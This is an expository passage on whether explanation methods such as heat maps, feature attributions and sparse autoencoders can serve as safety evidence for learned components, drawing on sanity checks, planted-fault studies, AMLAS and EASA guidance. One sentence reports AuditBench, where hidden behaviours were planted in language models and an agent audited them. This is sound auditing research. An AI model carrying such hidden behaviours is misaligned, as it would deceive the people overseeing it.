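A formal explanation lets an assessor claim that a network will give the same answer for a particular image if the listed pixels stay the same and the others change by no more than ε. This is certain if the verifier is correct and the network on the aircraft is the one the developers analysed. The claim does not cover the next image or larger changes. If a pedestrian's shadow disappears, many pixels change by far more than 5%, so a detector could depend on the shadow even if every shadow pixel is outside the explanation. The proof also does not show that the answer was right, since VeriX explains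 wrong answers in the same way.

The size of an explanation may also be useful, because VeriX+ reports that explanations tend to be larger when the network is wrong or the image is unlike its training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, explanation size distinguished digits from photographs of traffic signs with an AUROC of 0.98. That is an easy test, because traffic signs look nothing like digits. Detecting wrong answers on familiar kinds of image was harder. A classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence to do this was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

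An analysis of internal features supports a broader but less certain claim. An assessor of the landing system could say that, across a large set of test images, the head relied mainly on features that occur in all four image sources. A regulator needs this kind of claim about the whole model before release, but it depends on how the researchers measured reliance and separated content from style. A feature named "runway edge" might respond to something else that usually appears beside runways. The analysis also covers only the last set of vectors, so it does not explain how the earlier layers produced the features.

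Computing time is less of an obstacle here, since Valentin and colleagues broke down more than 12 million patch vectors from their test images. It is harder to decide what the features mean and which ones a landing system should have. Valentin and colleagues write that certification still requires, among other steps, a formal specification of the expected features and a check on whether the results are stable after retraining. A retrained network produces new vectors, so its developers would have to look for the features again and someone would have to check what they mean.

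## Testing whether explanations reveal faults

An explanation is evidence about a fault only if it would have looked different had the fault been present. Suppose developers submit heat maps in which a pedestrian detector highlights people's bodies. If a detector that depended on shadows would have produced much the same maps, the assessor can't use them to judge whether this detector depends on shadows. Researchers can test whether explanations reveal faults by building networks with known faults and checking whether the explanations show them.

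Testing whether an explanation helps a person find a fault is different from testing whether it is faithful to the model or stays the same under small changes to the input. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead, because several quite different ones may fit the model equally well.

### Measuring faithfulness and stability

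Researchers usually test a heat map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, a few at a time, and recording the model's score. If the model relies on those pixels, the score should fall quickly. A lower average score during the deletion indicates a more faithful heat map.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied this test to 600 pedestrians detected in two sets of driving video, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the detection changes, averaged 0.112. EigenCAM, a faster method that summarises the activity of one layer, averaged 0.350. Lower scores are better, so EigenCAM's maps were much less faithful.

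This measure also depends on the detection's initial strength. A score that starts at 0.2 and never falls averages 0.2, which looks better than the 0.4 average of a score that falls steadily from 0.8 to zero, although the deleted pixels made no difference to the weaker detection. In Florez-Zela's data, the correlation between the measure and the initial strength was 0.76 for D-RISE, so the weakest detections, which matter most for safety, appeared to have the best explanations. Among detections of medium strength, D-RISE was still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, even with the same detector, so developers should repeat the test for each operating domain.

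Deleting pixels also creates images unlike any in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the results depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the score for the predicted class or the correct one. In *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI for vehicles, explanations were more faithful for pruned networks, from which developers had removed less important parts, than for ordinarily trained ones.

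A stability test makes a change to the input that is too small to affect the output, such as adding faint noise, and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Researchers have made saliency maps fail this test by changing images in ways too small to see. But stability alone is weak evidence that a map explains the network, because a program that only traced the outlines in an image would produce very stable maps without revealing anything about the network.

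### Networks with random weights

Some popular saliency methods behaved much like such a program. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so a faithful map should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

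Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to the score in a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Randomizing the weights hardly changed its maps, which looked very much like the output of an edge detector.

With integrated gradients, the researchers could still make out a bird in the map after randomising several blocks of layers, although the ranking of pixels by positive and negative contribution stopped correlating with the original ranking almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map. Someone judging the map by eye might not have noticed that the network was broken.

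*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check's results depend on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. Developers should therefore run the check on their own task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the check to networks that also have to locate objects, such as pedestrian detectors. Passing the check shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map would reveal a fault.

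### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted specific faults. In one test they pasted every training bird onto a sky and every training dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds well enough to tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. The heat maps put weight on the background.

Other faults, such as wrong training labels, were harder to see. The researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, then took two networks, one that had learned an image's wrong label and one that had learned the right one, and compared their maps of that image. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

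In a further experiment, 54 people took the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. Networks without a fault got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the type of map. Networks trained on wrong labels got 1 or 2, but mainly because participants could see that the predictions were wrong. Networks that relied on the background got 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for these networks did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network.

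A safety assessor has the same difficulty, because a detector that relies on a shortcut usually gives the right answer in tests. The researchers caution that people may depend less on the predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dog breeds.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone detect a false cue without knowing what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag added as the false cue to every training image in the pre-puberty class. In other versions the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

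To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps of spurious networks highlighted it fairly well. For bone age, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The methods did poorly on blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

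Someone who does not know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. The researchers compared maps from spurious and normal networks for these images and concluded that the methods would not reveal the tag. Their figures are less clear, because the similarity on bone age was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. But in practice a developer has no normal copy of the network for comparison, and a difference would not show what was wrong.

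A study with 200 participants gives better evidence. They rated dog-breed networks on the same kind of five-point scale, and the researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. Some saw no explanation, while others saw heat maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on concepts that the user names. The median ratings were:

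| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made participants a little more doubtful about the spurious network, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it, and TCAV, which produces those scores, can measure only concepts that somebody has thought of.

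*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post hoc methods may detect unknown cues. It also compares explanations of networks with and without such a cue, so it is more useful for choosing a method than for judging a single network.

A heat map of a test image cannot show a cue that appears only in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red square to training images of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight the missing square, but a method that traced the mistake back to pixels in the training images identified the square as the cause.

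Bad explanations can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied a few examples of a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new images. Those who had seen uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those who had seen none.

### Wrong answers at a new hospital

Heat maps might still warn a user that a particular output is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at the same hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

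The maps passed the random-weights test. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped separate right findings from wrong ones. Adding this measure to a check based mainly on the network's confidence never improved the AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, the relationship reversed between hospitals. At the first hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than others of similar confidence, while in Hanoi more concentrated maps were associated with correct findings. A check tuned at the first hospital therefore worked worse in Hanoi when it included the maps.

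The network's confidence was more useful than the concentration of its maps for filtering out wrong findings. Keeping the more confident half of its findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%. Chapagai and colleagues tested one property of the maps and did not ask radiologists to use them, so a person might notice something that this measure missed.

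### Testing internal features

Researchers have begun to test internal-feature methods in similar ways. The features that Valentin and colleagues found fitted their landing system's vectors closely, but a close fit does not prove that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four sparse autoencoders, which are networks that search for such features, on artificial data made from known features. Three of them accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features, and one of those three found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth found 99.9%. Like the landing system's method, it strictly limits how many features can be active at once. On more realistic data, the fourth found 43% and the others 7% to 9%.

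Testing many features also produces false discoveries. If researchers test 512 features and accept a 5% chance of error for each, about 26 will pass by chance even if none matters. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that the usual ways of validating features do not control for this. It also criticises naming a feature from the examples that activate it most as subjective. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to make this judgement. They look at five chest X-rays per feature and score the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). The agents save labour, but developers still need to check their scores by changing the feature or the image.

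According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders show promise for finding simple spurious cues but often fail on data unlike the training data. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 language models and had an AI agent look for them. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with simpler tools that only sent the models varied prompts. Pedestrian detectors may differ from language models, but an assessor can still ask whether an internal method finds anything that ordinary testing would miss.

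### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions, no way of reading explanations from methods that are complete and linear is guaranteed to beat guessing. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the output's change from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

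Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an output would change if one input changed within a certain range. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "yes", and specificity the chance of correctly answering "no", each for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the contributions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as ordinary neural networks.

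A detector whose score depends only on the darkness of a shadow shows why. The darkness is 0.8 in the current image and 0 at the baseline. With a single input, completeness requires the contribution to equal the score for this image minus the score at the baseline. Three networks could behave like this:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
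| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A and B have the same contribution, but making the shadow slightly lighter or darker affects only B. C has a large contribution, although slight changes do not affect it. The contributions therefore do not show which network is sensitive to slight changes.

Explanations might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on ten networks trained on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, whereas an assessor usually cares about larger regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some reason to prefer explanations that use groups of inputs.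 It proves that contributions assigned to single inputs can fail even for very simple models if the inputs are correlated, but it also gives a positive result for groups.

### Asking a narrower question

In the shadow example, the contributions correctly show how much the score would fall if the shadow disappeared completely. The mistake was to use them to judge the effect of slight changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to this kind of mismatch between method and question. With several inputs, the contributions may not show the effect of complete removal either. In the earlier braking example, the camera's Shapley value was 0.5, but losing the camera while the radar still worked lowered the score by 0.6.

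The plain gradient reliably shows how the output responds to very small changes in the input. For larger changes, the assessor can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the assessor wants to detect an output change of 1% when one input varies by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting it. If ten pixels vary together, it takes about 20,000 trials for the chance to exceed 90%.

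A whole image has far too many pixels to test every combination, but an assessor rarely needs to. The test without shadows, for example, needs only one edited copy of each image. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, and notes that finding shortcuts from heat maps requires experts to review many maps by hand.

Developers can also use unedited data. The method in *UNMASK* (2026), designed for text, examines cases where a suspected cue is present but the label associated with it is wrong. If the classifier gives that label more often in these cases than when the cue is absent, it may be relying on the cue. For a pedestrian detector, developers could take images without people and check whether false detections are more common in those with a person-shaped shadow.

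### When methods disagree

Developers often get conflicting explanations of the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants had encountered this in their daily work. Explanations also conflicted in the X-ray study. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly agreed on which findings had maps concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.45.

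Correlated inputs make some disagreement unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be all three of faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a camera and a radar provide almost the same information. Two training runs might produce equally accurate models, one relying more on the camera and the other on the radar. A faithful ranking would put the camera first for one model and the radar first for the other. To keep the ranking stable, the developers must misrepresent one model or leave the two sensors unranked.

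Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a weakness. For example, LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs that may look nothing like real ones.

A developer with many explanations to choose from can submit the most reassuring one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that even a single method can produce many explanations of one output. The assessor should therefore ask developers to choose the method and its settings before they see the results, and to report everything they tried.

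### What an assessor should require

Developers should name the fault that an explanation is supposed to rule out, and show that their method exposes it when it is present. SMIRK's developers could train ten copies of the network on images in which only pedestrians have shadows, and ten on images in which shadows are equally common with and without people. They could then remove the shadows from test images to confirm that only the first ten networks depend on them. Reviewers who have not been told about the shadows would study the explanations and decide which networks to reject. If they reject eight of the ten faulty networks but also seven of the ten sound ones, the explanations are of little use. Other reviewers should judge the same networks using only the networks' predictions and confidence, to show what the explanations add.

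The assessor should also ask for the random-weights test and repeated runs with slightly altered images. All these tests should use images from the operating domain, including its most difficult conditions. The developers should repeat them if they retrain the network on different data or change its design.

Even a good result covers only faults similar to the planted one, so a method that exposes shadows may still miss haze.

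## Where explanations fit in a safety case

Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector have run a planted-fault test in which reviewers using heat maps rejected nearly all the networks that depended on shadows. The maps for the detector the developers want to sell highlight people's bodies. To use these maps in a safety case, they have to state what the maps are evidence for and why an assessor should accept that evidence.

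*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here the claim is that the detector does not depend on shadows, and the maps are the evidence. The argument is that the maps would probably have looked different if the detector did depend on shadows, which the planted-fault test supports. Without that test, the developers would have no good reason to think the maps support the claim.

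Other claims in the safety case depend on the claim about shadows. If the detector ignores shadows, its results on sunny days are a better guide to its performance under cloud. This helps show that, throughout the operating domain, the detector meets the detection rate required to keep the risk of missing a pedestrian acceptable. The explanation is several steps away from the hazard, and it supports the safety case only if every step holds.

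Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in safety cases into seven overlapping families. Explanations of a model's internal workings fall into the family they call mechanistic. The other six are empirical, comparative, expert-driven, formal, and model-based evidence, and data from operation. They focus mainly on generative AI, but most of the evidence in a pedestrian detector's safety case would also come from these other six families.

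### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, sets out which claims developers should make and what evidence they should collect. It has six stages, and at the end of each one the developers fill in a template argument with the details of their component. SMIRK's developers used an earlier version of AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an invented stop-sign detector for an automated car.

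In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the detector must do from the safety requirements for the whole car. It must recognise a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. These figures depend on how fast the car travels, how well it brakes on a bad road and how many signs a careful human driver would miss. They also depend on the rest of the software. At ten frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means about one false detection every ten seconds, so the car must not stop because of a detection in a single frame.

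In the requirements stage, developers turn these figures into targets for the model. They use mean average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses signs, reports false ones or draws its boxes in the wrong place, and require at least 0.90. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or half hidden. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify this translation. This matters because a detector that found 90% of the signs and never reported a false one could score 0.90 while falling short of the original requirement of 95%.

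Developers then have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove the signs that do not exist on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. In the learning stage, they train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices in a log, and pick the model with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

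Verification must be independent of development. It uses deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. Where possible, developers add a mathematical proof, for example that fog below a certain density cannot change the result for any image in the verification set. In the deployment stage, they check that the model still works on the car's computer. In the example, this requires a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so they repeat the tests on that hardware. They also plan how to detect when conditions no longer match their assumptions.

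Developers have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, software that recommends treatment for sepsis, and SMIRK. The scoping and requirements stages of the sepsis project were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. These projects show that people can follow the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case.

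None of the six template arguments contains a claim about explanations. Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability as one of several practical aims that influence a design, along with reuse, and ask developers to show that pursuing such aims does not compromise safety. Developers can therefore complete an AMLAS safety case without explaining the model. In separate papers, however, Ward and Habli and Jia and colleagues identify places where explanations could help:

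| Stage | Useful explanations | What developers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prototypical examples | Which kinds of case the data represent well or badly |
| Learning | Influential and adversarial examples | Which training examples cause errors, and how to make the model more robust |
| Verification | Rankings of inputs, counterfactuals | Whether the model relies on sensible inputs, and how easily its output changes |
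| Deployment | Rankings and counterfactuals for single outputs | Why the model gave a particular output |

The table omits scoping and requirements because there is no model to explain yet. People still need to justify the requirements to the assessor.

Explanations can probably contribute most to verification. Under AMLAS, developers argue that their test data are good enough to verify the intent of a requirement as well as its wording. A network might recognise stop signs partly by the white line painted on the road in front of them. It would pass any test in which every sign had such a line, but it might miss a temporary sign at roadworks. An explanation could reveal the problem, and the developers could then add test images without the line. The safety case would rely mainly on the new test results and cite the explanation as the reason for collecting them.

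Developers should also check which version of the model they explained. Jia and colleagues advise regenerating explanations whenever the model is updated. It also makes sense to regenerate them after a conversion like the one in the stop-sign example, because the less precise weights could change what the network responds to.

### The right method, context and format

Ward and Habli provide the template argument that AMLAS lacks. The template's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers first state why the project needs interpretability, for example so that investigators can study accidents, and then support the claim in three parts.

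The method must give the kind of explanation the project needs and be faithful enough to the model. A ranking of inputs for one patient does not help an assessor who needs to know about the whole model. The context must also be right, and Ward and Habli divide it into time, setting and audience. A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, whereas an automated car may need to provide one only after an incident. The setting is wrong if engineers can produce explanations in their office but doctors cannot see them in the clinic. Finally, the audience must be able to understand the format. For the question about shadows, the audience is the assessor, the time is before release, and a suitable format might be a table of detection rates with and without shadows.

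The template does not define "sufficiently", so developers and assessors have to agree for each project how faithful an explanation must be and how many clinicians have to understand it. The template does make them discuss faithfulness and comprehension separately, which is useful because clinicians can easily understand an unfaithful explanation or fail to understand a faithful one.

Ward and Habli apply the template to Google DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease from retinal scans. One neural network maps the types of tissue in the scan. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis, a referral recommendation and confidence levels. Nobody has explained either network, but clinicians can read the map, and the two steps resemble how they normally work.

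The explanation method here is the structure of the system itself. Ward and Habli consider it faithful by definition because the system draws a map and then diagnoses from it. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who see the map in the clinic alongside each diagnosis, in a format they already know. If a diagnosis looks wrong, they can compare the map with the scan. If the map is wrong, that points to an error in the first network, and if it is correct, that points to an error in the second. An assessor can also test the two networks separately.

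This makes the system partly transparent, but it doesn't explain why the first network labelled a patch as a certain tissue or how the second weighs one patch against another. The map might also carry information that clinicians don't notice, as the concept scores did in the models that identified birds. An assessor could check for this by asking a clinician to alter some maps by hand and predict how each diagnosis should change, then comparing those predictions with the second network's diagnoses.

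Ward and Habli's argument ultimately rests on the map and the system's structure. This evidence establishes that clinicians have something readable. To show that the map helps them, the developers would need a trial in which clinicians with the map caught more wrong diagnoses than clinicians without it.

A readable map can introduce a hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system in clinical use whose developers had to revise their hazard analysis after deployment. One new hazard was that the system could make a correct diagnosis but produce a map that marked too little of the tissue. A doctor who trusted the map might then underestimate how far the cancer had spread.

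### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues went further and used explanations as evidence in part of a safety argument. Their convolutional network, like the two that McDermid and colleagues compared, predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The safety requirement is that the prediction must be timely. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia.

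The argument first has to justify using an opaque network at all. The network had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, which is much easier to interpret, and 0.808 for a decision tree. Rudin's weaker rule requires this comparison, and the difference is large. But a plain neural network scored only 0.784, whereas McDermid and colleagues' plain network performed about as well as their convolutional one. The two studies may have prepared their data differently. Even so, an assessor should ask how much effort went into improving the simpler models.

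Jia and colleagues then used influential examples to decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and chose a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator. To find out which training examples had misled the other network, they estimated the influence of each one:

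influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L is the network's error on a patient. ∇L(train) measures how the error on one training patient changes as the network's weights change, and ∇L(test) measures the same for the test patient. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limit the training patient's effect on the weights. A positive result means that counting the training patient more heavily in training would increase the error on the test patient.

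Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again, and Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the training data. The medical reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it concerns only one test patient, and three out of 15 would be unremarkable if a fifth of the training patients had needed the tube again.

For verification, they ranked the inputs by their average contribution over the whole data set. The patient's alertness came first, followed by the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Several of these correspond to items on a published checklist that doctors use to decide whether to remove the breathing tube. The ranking supports a claim that the network's predictions have a valid clinical basis. That claim rests on two smaller ones: that the ranking method was a reasonable choice, and that clinical evidence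 supports the result.

A claim about faithfulness is missing here. Jia and colleagues chose the DeepLIFT method because it avoids some known weaknesses of gradients. That is a reason to try it, but Ward and Habli's template would also require evidence that the ranking is faithful to this network. Without that evidence, an assessor can't rule out that the ranking looks sensible but misrepresents how the network works.

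Jia and colleagues also use counterfactuals to support the claim that the network is robust. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, and any score above 0.5 meant that she should stay. They generated three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. Each changed at least five of the 25 inputs, and all three included a successful breathing trial, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode. They take this as a sign of robustness, since no small change reversed the prediction. But the program that generated these versions searched for a few varied and plausible examples, and did not prove that a smaller change would fail to reverse the prediction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough and mark the claim as unfinished.

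Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods cannot assure safety by themselves, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them. Clinicians still have to judge whether the model should behave as it does, and other parts of the safety argument need different evidence. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in showing that developers built the software correctly, and expect clinical trials will often be needed before doctors can use such a system.

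### Learning assurance before explanation

EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanation. Learning assurance requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, handles new data and is robust.

An assessor has little reason to study an explanation until the developers can produce good records of the network and its training data. If they cannot establish which images they trained the network on, a list of influential examples may be incomplete. If they cannot show that the network in the aircraft is the one they analysed, the explanation may describe a different network. Good records do not, however, make an explanation faithful.

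Explanations can then improve the learning process. If an explanation reveals bias that remains after training, the developers can correct the data, retrain the model and produce a new explanation. They may have to repeat these steps several times, so the order applies more to the final argument than to the daily work.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project, tried to build explanations into development from the start. It worked on cars, trains and spacecraft, where developers have to follow established functional-safety standards. According to HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, the researchers designed a safety-management framework and a software architecture that learned components could fit into. They also designed deep-learning components for that architecture and used explanation methods throughout the components' development.

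HiPEAC, a European computing network, announced a webinar on this "explainability by design" and described what the project had built, but gave no measurements. An assessor would want to know how much extra work the explanations required and whether they exposed faults that ordinary tests had missed.

### Relying on safeguards instead

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, and expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. It also limits where they can use learned components. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA said it would not initially accept any at the two most demanding development levels for aircraft. Its reasons were that experience was limited and some methods for showing compliance did not exist yet, so a better explanation would not have lifted the restriction.

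In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a thorough understanding of any critical component, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They conclude that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and protect the system with simpler safeguards, ideally conventional ones that they can fully verify. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) makes a similar case for using diverse components and several layers of defence, which reduce the trust that engineers have to place in any one learned component.

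Many explanation methods do poorly in tests with planted faults, which is a good reason to prefer this approach where it works. A related way to avoid explaining a network is to derive its permitted error rate from the safety analysis of the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so losing the warning is only a minor failure. The safety analysis allows the detector to cause four missed warnings in 10,000 flights. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this rate, which allows the detector to miss about one sign in 5,000.

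The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and other software confirms the sign if the network reports it in enough of them. If the network's misses are independent and seven detections are enough, it could miss the sign in about 8% of images and still meet the target. Under the same assumption, if one detection were enough, it could miss the sign in almost half of the images, although the pilots would get more false warnings. An assessor could accept either figure without knowing how the network recognises a sign.

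The assumption of independence is the weak point, as it was in the fault tree with two brake channels. If glare spoils one image, it may spoil all 12. If every miss affected the whole sequence, a miss rate of 8% would be 400 times too high. The developers would then need to find out what causes long runs of misses, and explanations of the failed images might help.

A learned component may not need to be explained for safety approval if a safeguard stops all its dangerous outputs, contains no learned parts and does no harm when it acts. Suppose a neural network plans routes for a warehouse robot, and a conventional laser scanner cuts the power when anything comes too close. The assessor needs to understand the scanner, the power switch and the robot's stopping distance, and to check that the planner cannot disable the scanner or the switch. The planner may choose strange routes, but the robot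 will stop before it hits anyone. Stopping does no harm because the robot can wait.

SMIRK shows why this is harder on a road. A conventional safeguard could brake whenever the radar found an object on a collision course, and it would brake for many of the pedestrians that the network missed. But it would also brake for harmless objects, and SMIRK's network is there to prevent this ghost braking. Engineers often use a learned component because no simple rule can do its job, and in those cases a simple safeguard can replace it only if the system can be more cautious than necessary.

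More capable safeguards may need learned components of their own. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby point out that any system that interacts with the world needs an accurate model of its surroundings. In an automated car, a learned perception system builds this model, and they say nobody can assure the model's accuracy. Engineers can easily explain and verify a rule that keeps the car two seconds behind the vehicle in front, but the rule fails if the perception system misses that vehicle.

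The safeguard then needs explaining instead, and the assessor must ask what its perception relies on and where it fails. These questions may be easier to answer for the safeguard than for the original component. A safeguard that only has to decide whether the road ahead is clear does not need to distinguish a child from a cyclist, and it can treat doubtful cases as obstacles if the car can slow down safely.

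Bloomfield and Rushby list explanations, diversity, layers of defence and very small operating domains as ways to reduce the trust that such a safeguard needs. Explanations could help developers check diversity, for example. Two detectors that both respond to shadows may miss the same people on a cloudy day. If the detectors appear to use different features, developers have some reason to expect different failures, but they should still run both on the same difficult images and count how often they fail together.

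SMIRK already has a learned safeguard, a second network that rejects images too unlike the training data. If that network relied mainly on the background, it could accept an image of a child on a familiar country road even though the pedestrian detector had never been trained on images of children.

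## Explanations for operators while the system runs

SMIRK's second network can block a detection by itself, but many safeguards work by alerting a person. A landing system may warn pilots that its position estimate is doubtful, or an automated car may signal its driver to take over. The safety case then depends on someone noticing the alert, understanding it and acting correctly in the time available. The assessor has to judge whether ordinary operators, including tired and distracted ones, will manage this.

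A running system can show operators a confidence figure for an output, a warning that conditions are outside its operating domain, or a reason for an action. Developers can check confidence figures and warnings against recorded data. Reasons are harder to check, because a plausible reason may have had nothing to do with the action.

### Confidence and calibration

Under objective EXP-04 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the system should be able to indicate a confidence level for the learned component's output, based on actual measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty. Ordinary training does not guarantee that outputs with a raw network score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, even though such scores often look like probabilities.

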